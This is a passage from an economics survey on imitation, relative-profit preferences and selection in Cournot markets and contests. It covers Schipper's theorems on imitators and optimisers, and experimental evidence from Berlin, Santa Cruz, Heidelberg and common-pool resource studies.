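Suppose two of the three Cournot firms make 30 units each, whatever the third does. The third firm plays its best reply of 15 units and earns 225, while the other two earn 450 each. The optimiser has still chosen correctly, since it would earn nothing if it also made 30 units.

The optimiser falls behind because it holds back output to keep the price up, which benefits the firms that sell the most. The same happens on a commons, where a user who holds back raises the average return for everyone who doesn't.

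The committed firms earn more than the optimiser, but all three firms earn less than the Nash profit of 506.25. Whether commitment can raise a firm's profit above the Nash level depends on how many firms commit.

| Firms committed to 30 | Output of each optimiser | Profit of each committed firm | Profit of each optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | – | 506.25 |
| 1 | 20 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
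| 3 | – | 0 | – |

A single committed firm earns more than its rivals and more than it would in the Nash equilibrium. It would earn the most, 675, by committing to 45 units. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of advantage in 1934, in a model with an "independent" firm and a "dependent" one that adapts to it.

### Does selection favour profit maximisers?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if no manager does the calculation, because competition drives out firms that don't. Armen Alchian had suggested in 1950 that firms may instead end up maximising relative profit. Tjalling Koopmans remarked in 1957 that if selection justifies assuming profit maximisation, economists should model the selection.

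Schipper tried to prove Friedman's conjecture in a Cournot market and concluded that it is false there. In the model, some firms are imitators, who copy the output that earned the most in the last round. The others are optimisers, who play a best reply to their rivals' last-round outputs. As in Vega-Redondo's all-imitator model, firms choose from a grid of outputs, don't always revise their choice, and occasionally make mistakes.

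Schipper assumes that demand is strictly decreasing and that the slope of the best reply lies strictly between −1 and 0. Optimisers therefore cut their output when others expand, but by less than the expansion, so total output still rises. No grid satisfies this condition exactly, because when rivals add one grid step, the best reply would have to fall by more than zero but less than one step. The condition makes sense for continuous outputs, which a fine grid approximates. In the three-firm market the slope is −1/2, and one can check the conclusions directly.

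Without mistakes, the market can come to rest only in what Schipper calls a pseudo-Stackelberg state:

- all imitators make the same output;
- each optimiser plays its best reply;
- the imitators earn strictly more than the optimisers, unless all firms make the same output.

Imitators then have nobody better to copy, and optimisers have no reason to change their choice. If two of the three firms are imitators making q units each, the optimiser makes 45 − q. Each imitator earns q(45 − q) and the optimiser earns (45 − q)².

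| Output of each imitator | Output of the optimiser | Profit of each imitator | Profit of the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 506.25 | 506.25 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 400 |
| 30 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| 37.5 | 7.5 | 281.25 | 56.25 |

The Nash equilibrium is the only one of these states in which the optimiser earns as much as the imitators, and a single mistake is enough to move the market out of it. If an imitator mistakenly raises its output from 22.5 to 30, it earns more than the other two firms. The second imitator then copies it, and the optimiser cuts its output to 15. The market therefore spends a lasting share of its time in states where the imitators earn more than the optimiser, and on average they earn strictly more.

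### Where quasi-submodularity enters

Schipper's general theorem requires one of the resting states to be a "pseudo-Stackelberg solution". In this state, the optimisers play best replies, and the imitators' output is the best one when total output is held fixed, as if they took the price as given.

For example, suppose each firm in the three-firm market pays an extra q²/2 to make q units, and only one firm is an imitator. In the solution, the imitator makes 30 units and earns 450, while the optimisers make 15 each and earn 337.5 each. In the Nash equilibrium, all three would make 18 each and earn 486 each, so the imitator again earns more than its rivals but less than it would at Nash.

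The proof that one mistake can lead from the Nash equilibrium to the solution goes as follows.

1. Let q* be the imitators' output in the solution and Q* the total. At Q*, q* is strictly better than any other output, including the lower Nash output.
2. Suppose that one imitator switches from the Nash output to q* and the optimisers adjust. Because they retreat by less than the others expand, the total is at most Q*.
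3. The higher output q* is strictly better at Q*, so by quasi-submodularity it is also strictly better at this smaller total.
4. The firm that switched therefore earns more than the others. Any remaining imitators copy it, and the market reaches the solution.

Ordinary quasi-submodularity is enough here because the solution already requires a strict optimum. With constant unit costs there is no strict optimum. In the original three-firm market, two price-taking imitators would make 45 units each and the optimiser would make none. All three would earn zero, so the imitators might copy the optimiser and stop producing. Schipper points out this difficulty but also illustrates the solution with a market with constant unit costs. The imitators' advantage in the three-firm market doesn't depend on the solution, since a single mistake leads from the Nash equilibrium to a state where the imitators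 make 30 units each and the optimiser makes 15.

The theorem doesn't imply that the market settles at the solution. In an example with five firms, one of them an imitator, Schipper shows that every pseudo-Stackelberg state is stochastically stable. A large enough mistake can push the price so low that all firms lose money. They then shut down, and the market can recover into a different state.

### How much this tells against Friedman

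If higher-earning firms expand or attract more followers, imitators replace optimisers. Schipper reports that in an earlier version of the paper, which models this selection explicitly, the only stable population consists entirely of imitators. In the three-firm market, these imitators would end up earning nothing.

The argument assumes that selection compares firms within one market. If investors could compare firms across many separate markets, three optimisers earning 506.25 each would outperform three imitators earning nothing. Schipper also acknowledges that Friedman probably had perfect competition in mind, where taking the price as given and maximising profit are equivalent.

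In Schipper's model, optimisers lose even though they can work out best replies at no cost. John Conlisk had shown in 1980 that imitators can survive alongside optimisers, but his optimisers paid for their sophistication.

Schipper's optimisers react only to the last round, so one could object that they are not very clever. Schipper replies that optimisers who considered a longer history would probably just adjust more slowly. Schipper also argues that even optimisers who could predict the imitators' next output could do no better than play a best reply to it. If they found a more profitable output, the imitators would copy it. Schipper doesn't prove this or consider optimisers who deliberately steer the imitators.

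An optimiser would not want to become an imitator either. At outputs of 30, 30 and 15, the optimiser earns 225, but if it became an imitator, all three firms would earn zero. Schipper describes imitation as a commitment that an optimiser rejects because it would lower its profit, even though it would improve its relative position.

Schipper concedes that the result probably fails if imitators remember more than one round, since they may then return to the Nash output, as they do when all firms imitate. But Schipper suspects that imitators with long memories would earn less than those with short memories.

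### Imitation against an opponent who knows everything

*Unbeatable Imitation* examines by how much an ideal opponent could beat an imitator in a repeated symmetric two-player game. The idea came from an experiment in which people played against programmed learners. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than the imitator's own, and otherwise repeats its own action. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first action, never makes mistakes, and maximises its total payoff lead over the imitator across infinitely many rounds.

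Imitation is subject to a money pump if the opponent's total lead can grow without limit. It is "essentially unbeatable" if the total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each receives 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver receives 1 and the other receives 4. An opponent who goes straight against a swerving imitator gains a lead of 3, but only once, because the imitator then goes straight too. If the opponent keeps going straight, both receive 0 from then on. An opponent who cared about its own payoff would do better to keep swerving and receive 3 in every round.

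In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats the imitator's next move. The paper proves that a finite game has a money pump exactly when, as here, each action in some set earns strictly less than another action in the set when the two meet. Given such a set, the opponent can keep choosing an action that beats the one the imitator has just copied. Conversely, an unlimited lead requires infinitely many wins, and with finitely many actions the imitator must eventually return to one it has abandoned. The actions in that cycle form such a set.

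A market with two firms and the same demand and costs as before has no such cycle. When the firms make x and y units, the first firm's lead is

(90 − x − y)(x − y) = (90 − x)x − (90 − y)y,

as long as the price is positive. If the imitator starts at 30, the two-firm Nash output, the opponent can gain a total lead of at most 225. It can do this by moving straight to 45 or in several steps, because the leads from the separate steps add up to the same amount. Once both firms make 45 units, they earn nothing, whereas they earned 900 each at 30.

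### Why the imitator moves towards the ESS

Contests don't have this additive form, so *Unbeatable Imitation* uses quasi-submodularity to cover them. Suppose a finite two-player aggregative game is quasi-submodular and has an ESS, and the payoff has a single peak in a player's own action at every fixed aggregate. Then imitation is not subject to a money pump.

The proof shows that the imitator gets trapped in a shrinking range of actions around the ESS.

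1. Suppose the imitator plays y, which is below the ESS s*, and let t lie between them. When s* meets y, s* does at least as well. Because the payoff has a single peak, t is also at least as good as y at that aggregate.
2. When t meets y instead, the aggregate is no larger. By quasi-submodularity, the higher action t is still at least as good as y. An action therefore never loses to one further from the ESS on the same side, so the imitator never moves further out on that side.
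3. The imitator may jump across the ESS, say from y to a higher action z that beats it. Suppose that it could then jump back to y or to some lower action u. This would require u to beat z.
4. Because the payoff has a single peak, y would then be at least as good as z at the aggregate of u and z. The aggregate of y and z is at least as large, so the lower action y would be at least as good as z there too. But z beat y at that aggregate, which is a contradiction.
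5. Every change therefore narrows the range of actions that the imitator can still reach. The number of actions is finite, so the opponent runs out of winning moves after finitely many steps.

In a two-player contest with a prize of 100 and r = 1, each player spends 25 in the Nash equilibrium and 50 in the ESS. If the imitator starts at 25, an opponent that jumps straight to 50 gains a payoff lead of 8.3. An opponent that raises its spending one unit at a time can build a total lead of about 9.7, so several small steps can gain more than one big one. But once both players spend 50, their expected payoffs are zero, down from 25 each per round at the start.

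The proposition needs the assumption that an ESS exists. The coded rock-paper-scissors game is strictly quasi-submodular but has no ESS, and the opponent can win forever in it. The proposition also needs the imitator to copy only when its opponent earned strictly more, a rule that the 2012 journal version of *Unbeatable Imitation* calls "imitate-if-better". Suppose that two firms sell the same good at a price equal to cost, and buyers choose the cheaper seller. If the imitator also copied when profits were equal, its opponent could raise its own price without losing anything and wait for the imitator to follow. The opponent could then undercut the imitator step by step until the price equalled cost again, and start over.

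With three players, two clever opponents can exploit an imitator even in an ordinary Cournot market. *Unbeatable Imitation* gives an example with the same demand and costs as the three-firm market.

| Round | Imitator's output | Opponents' outputs | Imitator's profit | Opponents' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.5, 22.5 | 0 | 1,012.5, 1,012.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 0, 68 | −11.25 | 0, −34 |
| 3 | 0 | 22.5, 22.5 | 0 | 1,012.5, 1,012.5 |
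| 4 | 22.5 | 68, 0 | −11.25 | −34, 0 |

Every second round, one opponent floods the market and the other produces nothing. The idle firm is the only one that doesn't lose money, so the imitator copies it and leaves the market to the other two. Schipper's reply about cleverer optimisers doesn't cover this kind of steering. The opponents earn 497.75 per round on average, far more than the imitator but slightly less than the Nash profit.

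### Caring about relative profit

A player can also gain an advantage from preferences that make it act more aggressively. In the 1980s, John Vickers and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that a firm in a linear Cournot model can earn more profit if it values relative profit or sales as well as its own profit.

Suppose some of the three firms maximise their own profit minus half their rivals' average profit, and everybody knows which firms do so. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, the firms earn the following profits.

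| Firms that care about relative profit | Profit of each such firm | Profit of each ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 506.25 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 474.6 | 284.8 |
| 3 | 330.6 | – |

Each firm earns more if it cares about relative profit, whatever the other firms' preferences. An ordinary firm facing two rivals that care about relative profit would raise its profit from 284.8 to 330.6 by doing the same. But each firm earns much less when all three care about relative profit than when none does.

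Kockesen, Ok and Sethi, in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, give conditions under which players who also care about relative payoffs earn strictly more than players who care only about their own, in certain classes of submodular and supermodular games. This holds in every equilibrium in which players with the same preferences choose the same action. The result compares two groups in the same equilibrium, so it doesn't imply that either group earns more than it would if nobody cared about relative payoffs. Kockesen, Ok and Sethi, in *Evolution of Interdependent Preferences in Aggregative Games*, apply the idea to aggregative games and ask which preferences survive. Hehenkamp, in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, finds this payoff advantage in games that are neither submodular nor supermodular, and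 applies the conditions to two-player contests.

### Optimism and ignorance

Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Schipper (2020), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, studies players who are unsure what their opponents will do and have little confidence in their own predictions. Such a player evaluates an action by

δ[α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff] + (1 − δ) × predicted payoff.

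The best and worst payoffs are the highest and lowest the action could give across all possible actions of the opponents. Ignorance is measured by δ and optimism by α, both between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the player ignores predictions and never reacts to what the opponents do.

Suppose that each of the three Cournot firms can make at most 30 units. In the best case a firm's rivals make nothing, and in the worst case they make 60 units between them. A completely ignorant firm therefore maximises

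α(90 − q)q + (1 − α)(30 − q)q,

which gives q = 15 + 30α, up to the limit of 30. With α = 1/4 it happens to make the Nash output. With α = 1/2 it makes 30, the aggregate-taking output, and no firm with different beliefs can get ahead of it.

Schipper proves a general version for symmetric, strictly submodular aggregative games in which the total affects everyone's payoff in the same direction. If an ATS exists and some degree of optimism leads completely ignorant players to choose it, then optimistic ignorance is evolutionarily stable. It is also stable against any number of players switching to the same other preference. Schipper assumes submodularity in the others' actions as well as in the total. Quasi-submodularity would not be enough for this approach because the player maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, which may not be quasi-submodular even if each payoff is.

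Complete ignorance is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. In one of Schipper's examples, a firm that puts half its weight on its prediction is also stable if it is fully optimistic. In supermodular games, under further assumptions, pessimism replaces optimism.

Beliefs of this kind cannot change a player's choice when one action is best whatever the others do. In the flood barrier game where contributing is always best, both optimists and pessimists contribute, so no values of α and δ lead to the ESS of contributing nothing.

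### Beliefs about how the total responds

Possajennikov's result about players' beliefs, or conjectures, also appeared in a 2015 article and depends on the population. Only the belief that the total won't change can be stable within one finite group, but when players meet at random in an infinite population, stable beliefs must be correct at equilibrium.

Possajennikov calls a conjecture consistent if it equals the actual change in the total once the other players have adjusted to a small change in one player's action. In the infinite population, a player's success depends on their own payoff. If a player's conjecture changes, their action changes and the others adapt. The best conjecture leads the player to the most profitable point along the others' responses, where the player's belief about the response must be correct.

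In the three-firm market with the extra cost of q²/2, a firm with conjecture k chooses q so that

90 − Q − q = kq.

If all three firms share the conjecture, each makes 90/(4 + k) units. When one firm adds a unit and the other two adjust, the total rises by (1 + k)/(3 + k). Setting this equal to k gives k² + 2k − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Conjecture | Value of k | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
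|---|---|---|---|
| Others will not react (Nash) | 1 | 18 | 486 |
| Consistent | 0.41 | 20.4 | 380 |
| Total will not change | 0 | 22.5 | 253.1 |

Selection by absolute payoff therefore still leads these firms to produce more than the Nash output, but less than they would under selection by relative payoff.

In the standard contest with two players, any conjecture between 0 and 2 is consistent and stable in an infinite population, but with more than two players, no conjecture that leads to positive spending is. *Evolution of Consistent Conjectures in Semi-Aggregative Representation of Games* (Possajennikov, 2016) extends the consistency result to players with different payoff functions. Whatever conjectures the other players hold, a player's conjecture can be stable only if it is consistent.

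### Hidden commitments and large populations

A commitment can make rivals yield only if they know about it or learn to expect it. Suppose one of the three Cournot firms in the original market, without the extra cost, again cares about relative profit, but secretly. Its rivals assume it is an ordinary firm and make 22.5 units each. The firm makes 28.1 and earns 474.6, compared with 506.25 if it had ordinary preferences. Its commitment no longer raises its own profit, but it still earns more than its rivals, who earn 379.7 each.

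Several papers from the 2000s found that the advantage of committed preferences vanishes when others cannot observe them. Schipper responds that a completely ignorant player doesn't need to observe anything, since its action never depends on its opponents. This shows that the player can carry out its commitment, but not that others will yield to a commitment they cannot see. Carrying out the commitment is enough for relative success within one group, but not for absolute success. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), which studies how overconfidence and concern for others' payoffs evolve, also adapts its method to imperfectly observed preferences, and so treats observability as a matter of degree.

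Large populations remove the advantage for a different reason. One person's action hardly changes the total, so acting aggressively cannot make anyone else hold back. Lahkar (2019), in *Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games*, studies games in which everyone interacts with everyone else and some people's preferences differ from their material payoffs. People who care only about their own material payoff do best, whatever the mix of preferences.

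## What experiments show

In a laboratory Cournot market, volunteers play the firms, choosing an output each round and earning money in proportion to their profits. The experimenter sets demand and costs, and so knows the joint optimum, the Nash equilibrium and the competitive outcome. The experimenter also decides what the firms learn about each other. A firm can imitate only if it sees what individual rivals produced and earned, but it can work out a best reply from its rivals' total output and its own profit function.

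### What firms see of their rivals

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, ran Cournot markets with 120 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each market had four firms and lasted 40 rounds, with a unit cost of 1 and a price of 100 − Q, where Q is total output. Total output is 49.5 at the joint optimum, 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome, where every firm plays the ATS. To reproduce the inertia in Vega-Redondo's model, a simulated slot machine let each firm revise its output in two rounds out of three on average. The five treatments, with six markets each, differed only in the information firms received.

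| Knowledge of demand and costs | Sees each rival's output and profit | Average total output, rounds 6–40 | Average total output, rounds 21–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | no | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Complete | yes | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| A few general facts | yes | 105.1 | 96.4 |
| None | yes | 146.7 | 138.9 |
| None | no | 102.1 | 93.6 |

The first two rows give the cleanest test. Firms in both treatments had a calculator that showed their best reply, which doesn't depend on rivals' individual results. Yet in the last 20 rounds, firms that saw only their rivals' total were 17 per cent of the way from the Nash total to the competitive total, while firms that also saw individual results were 63 per cent of the way.

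In the third row, firms knew that the market was symmetric and stable and that the price fell with total output. Their average total output was close to the competitive total of 99. This average excludes one market, in which one subject produced the maximum in nearly every late round and two others shut down.

The last two rows are harder to explain by imitation. Firms that saw only their own profits could not copy anyone, but they still produced 93.6 units in total. Firms that saw their rivals but knew nothing about the market produced far more than 99 units and lost money in almost every round. Imitation should push output back down when it is above 99, because the smallest firm then loses least. Huck and colleagues suspected that these subjects had not understood the situation, so they added the treatment in the third row.

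Sixteen of the 24 subjects in the second treatment moved at least partly towards their best reply, 11 towards the average output of their rivals, and only 6 towards the output of the most profitable firm. Huck and colleagues suggest that these few imitators may have caused the higher output. One subject in the first treatment found a different way to profit from optimisers, periodically raising output to 100, waiting for the others to cut back, and then earning almost as much as a monopolist.

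Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) again found Cournot markets more competitive when firms saw individual actions and profits instead of aggregates, in a follow-up titled *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*. But information about rivals can also help firms to collude. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) compared three behavioural rules in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, following the firm that sets the best example to the joint optimum, and forming beliefs about rivals to the Nash equilibrium. They designed one information treatment to favour each rule, and the outcomes largely matched these predictions.

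The effect may depend on firms being alike. Huck and colleagues contrast their results with a 1996 experiment by Rassenti and others, in which the least efficient of five firms had a marginal cost parameter nine times that of the most efficient. Output in that experiment did not settle down, and information about rivals made no difference. A small cost advantage seems to matter much less. In the experiment with unequal fixed costs described earlier, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues found that the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

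### Copying rivals or copying counterparts

*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) varied which other players subjects could observe. Its 162 subjects played 60 rounds of a three-firm market with a price of 120 − Q and no costs. Each round, they chose one of five letters, which stood for outputs of 20 (the joint optimum), 23, 30 (Nash), 36 and 40 (the ATS). They knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two others, and that this relationship stayed the same every round.

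Subjects played in populations of nine. Each had a permanent role, X, Y or Z, and every round the computer formed three new groups with one player in each role. Some subjects saw the choices and profits of the two rivals in their group. Others saw those of their two counterparts, who had the same role in the other groups, and still others saw both.

Imitators who see their rivals should end up at the competitive output, for the reasons Vega-Redondo gave. Those who see their counterparts should end up at the Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to a best reply earns more than before and others in the same role copy the switch. Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated imitators who chose at random a fifth of the time.

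| Whom subjects saw | Long-run output of imitators | Average profit of simulated imitators | Average profit of subjects, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 40 | 205 | 605 |
| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 591 | 691 |
| Counterparts | 30 | 855 | 805 |

Profits are in the predicted order and the differences are statistically significant, although profits in the first round were about the same. The effect is much smaller than in the simulations. Subjects who saw their rivals earned 200 less than those who saw their counterparts, compared with 650 less for simulated imitators.

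When subjects could see their rivals, 41 per cent of their choices matched the most profitable action in their group in the previous round. Another 18 per cent repeated the subject's own action even though a rival's had earned more. In a third of cases, subjects switched to an action nobody in their group had used in the previous round. Across all treatments, 58 per cent of choices fitted a rule of either copying the best action or repeating one's own, compared with 35 per cent for simulated subjects who chose at random. About one subject in ten followed this rule more than 80 per cent of the time, and quite a few described themselves as imitators in a questionnaire afterwards.

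Subjects were more likely to copy when the payoff gap was large, although Vega-Redondo's rule does not require a large gap. They also copied rivals more readily than counterparts, even though they would face different rivals in the next round and did not know that all three roles had the same payoff function. In another repeated Cournot experiment, Bigoni found that subjects favoured strategies that had earned them higher profits before.

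### Twelve hundred rounds

Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the very long run, so 40 or 60 rounds are a weak test of it. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds and ran 1,200 of them in under two hours. Their 72 subjects at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in markets of two or three firms and changed partners after rounds 400 and 800. They saw everyone's output and profit but did not know the payoff function.

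Total revenue in the market was always 120, and each unit cost 10 to make. A firm's revenue was therefore 120 times its share of total output. This makes the market a rent-seeking contest with r = 1 in which players split the prize in proportion to their spending.

| | Output per firm, two firms | Output per firm, three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
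| ATS | 6 | 4 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median, rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Median, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

In the first 50 rounds, output was well above the Nash level, as in the earlier experiments. It then fell gradually below that level. In the last 400 rounds, the median profit in two-firm markets was 68.5, close to the joint optimum of 69 per firm. In three-firm markets it was 26.7, only a little above the Nash profit of 23.3 and far below the joint optimum of 49.

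Subjects got there by changing whom they followed, not by learning their best replies. In the first 50 rounds, they moved about 60% of the way towards the highest output in the market, which was also the most profitable one. In the last 50 rounds, they had nearly stopped doing this and instead moved towards their rivals' average output, by about a third of the distance with two firms and somewhat more than half with three. In a paid quiz at the end, most knew that a firm could gain by producing more at the joint optimum, but very few knew that the Nash output was the best reply to itself.

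Matching the average makes collusion possible. If rivals follow a cut in output, everyone's profit rises, and if they follow an increase, the firm that started it soon loses its gain. Subjects also tended to keep moving output in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit, and to reverse direction if it had lowered it. When all firms do this at once, they drift towards the joint optimum. Huck and colleagues simulated a similar rule in their four-firm market, and output settled at about 14.35 units per firm, not far above the joint optimum of 12.4. But in the actual experiment, subjects who saw only their own profits were still producing 23 units each in the second half.

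These results fit poorly with the imitation theory, which predicts that imitators reach the competitive output and stay near it in the long run. The subjects played competitively only for a time. They apparently noticed that their profits were falling, which Vega-Redondo's imitators never do. Memory of past profits doesn't fully explain the results either, because Alós-Ferrer's imitators with memory stay between the Nash and competitive outputs, and these subjects went below the Nash output.

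In this design, the joint optimum and the ATS were the lowest and highest outputs that subjects could choose, so subjects could not overshoot either by mistake. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with the demand and costs from the Berlin study, which put both outputs inside the range. Subjects stayed in the same market for all 1,200 rounds.

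| | Output per firm, two firms | Output per firm, four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 24.75 | 12.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 33 | 19.8 |
| ATS | 49.5 | 24.75 |
| Mean, rounds 1–50 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Mean, rounds 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 22.2 |

With two firms, average output again fell below Nash. With four firms, it stopped falling after about 600 rounds, roughly halfway between Nash and the ATS. Markets of the same size behaved differently, however. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained the joint optimum, and the other three settled near Nash. Of the six four-firm markets, three stayed close to the competitive total, and none colluded permanently. Six markets of each size is a small sample, but the imitation account evidently fits the four-firm markets better than the two-firm ones.

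*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports the usual finding of more collusion in smaller markets, but no effect of market size once the experimenters hold the incentives to collude constant. In standard designs, firms in larger markets also have weaker incentives to collude, so the difference in collusion may not be due to the number of firms itself.

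### People against programs

In 2010 Peter Duersch, Albert Kolb, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper published an experiment in which people played a two-firm Cournot market against a computer. The computer followed one of several learning rules, such as best replies, reinforcement or imitation, and subjects did not know which. According to *Unbeatable Imitation*, people on average easily earned more than every program except the one that copied the more successful player's action.

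In a two-firm version of the three-firm example, with the same demand and costs, a person can make 45 units against a program that plays best replies. The program cuts its output to 22.5 units, so the person earns 1,012.5 and the program earns 506.25. A program that imitates also makes 45 units, and both earn nothing. The experiment supports the theory that committed players earn more than optimisers, but it doesn't show that imitation earns high profits.

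### Common-pool resources

In experiments published in 1990, Walker, Gardner and Ostrom used the eight-player game described earlier, which has a joint optimum of 36 tokens, a Nash total of 64 and an aggregate-taking total of 72. Groups with 10 tokens per member kept a little under 40 per cent of the possible rent, about as much as in the Nash equilibrium. Groups with 25 tokens per member kept roughly none on average, because they lost heavily in the early rounds and recovered later.

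Neither Nash nor aggregate-taking behaviour predicts this difference, because the endowment doesn't affect the total investment under either. Confusion does predict it, because players who invested a random number of tokens would invest 40 in total on average if they had 10 each, but 100 if they had 25 each. At a total of 100, each token returns −2. Imitation of the best can't explain the losses either, since players saw only the group's total investment. Even when that total was close to 64, individuals seldom invested the 8 tokens that the symmetric equilibrium requires.

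In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner reported what happened when groups with 25 tokens each could talk or could pay to fine each other.

| What players could do | Share of possible rent | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

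Talking changes no payoffs and binds nobody, so the Nash and aggregate-taking predictions are the same with or without it. Yet talking more than doubled the rent, which is evidence for Ostrom's view that the game is only a baseline for what communities do. Fines imposed without discussion cost more than they gained, and left groups with less than if they could neither talk nor fine.

### Contests

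People in contest experiments usually spend far more than in the Nash equilibrium. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 experiments put the median excess at 72 per cent. Spite is one possible explanation, but the gap between ESS and Nash spending shrinks as the number of players grows, and is 12.5 per cent with nine players. Spite could therefore account for a typical excess in a small contest but not in a large one.

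People may also spend more than the Nash amount because they enjoy winning. In an experiment Sheremeta published in 2010, about 40 per cent of subjects spent money to win a prize worth nothing, though some of them may have been confused. Mistakes alone can also raise average spending, because the Nash amount is usually near the bottom of the range subjects can choose from, which leaves more room for mistakes above it than below. Wooyoung Lim, Alexander Matros and Theodore Turocy varied the number of contestants and found in 2014 that models of noisy choice fitted the data well.

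In 2013, Francesco Fallucchi, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested how information affects spending in contests. When contestants shared the prize in proportion to their spending and saw only their own earnings, average spending converged to the Nash level. Information about rivals' choices and earnings raised it, just as in the Cournot markets. When one contestant won the whole prize by lottery, subjects who saw only their own earnings often spent more in total than the prize was worth, and information about rivals reduced their spending. Imitation fits the results for the shared prize, but it can't explain why subjects overspent in the lottery when they couldn't see anyone to copy.

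### Telling imitation from spite and confusion

When subjects can see their rivals' profits, they may raise output either to copy the leader or to beat it. These motives would lead to different first moves if all four firms in the Berlin market started at the Nash output of 19.8. An imitator would stay there because no rival earns more. A player who maximises the lead over the others would raise output to 29.7, which lowers that player's profit from 392 to 294 but lowers each rival's to 196. Huck and colleagues' estimates include the best reply, the most profitable output and the average output, but not the lead-maximising output, so they don't show how many subjects acted out of spite.

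The distinction is harder to draw when subjects do not know the payoff function, because they cannot work out which action would increase their lead, and an attempt to get ahead looks like a random experiment. This problem affects one third of the choices in Apesteguia and colleagues' experiment, those that did not match any action the subject had just seen in the group.

A subject who mistakenly takes the price as given will also end up at the competitive output, even without imitation or spite. A contest with r slightly above 1 could distinguish this mistake from either motive, since it has an ESS but no ATS.

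All these games are strictly quasi-submodular, at least when the total is positive, so the experiments vary what players know but not whether the game has this property. A direct test of the property would give imitators the same information in a game that lacks it, such as Diamond's search model, where an ATS need not be an ESS.
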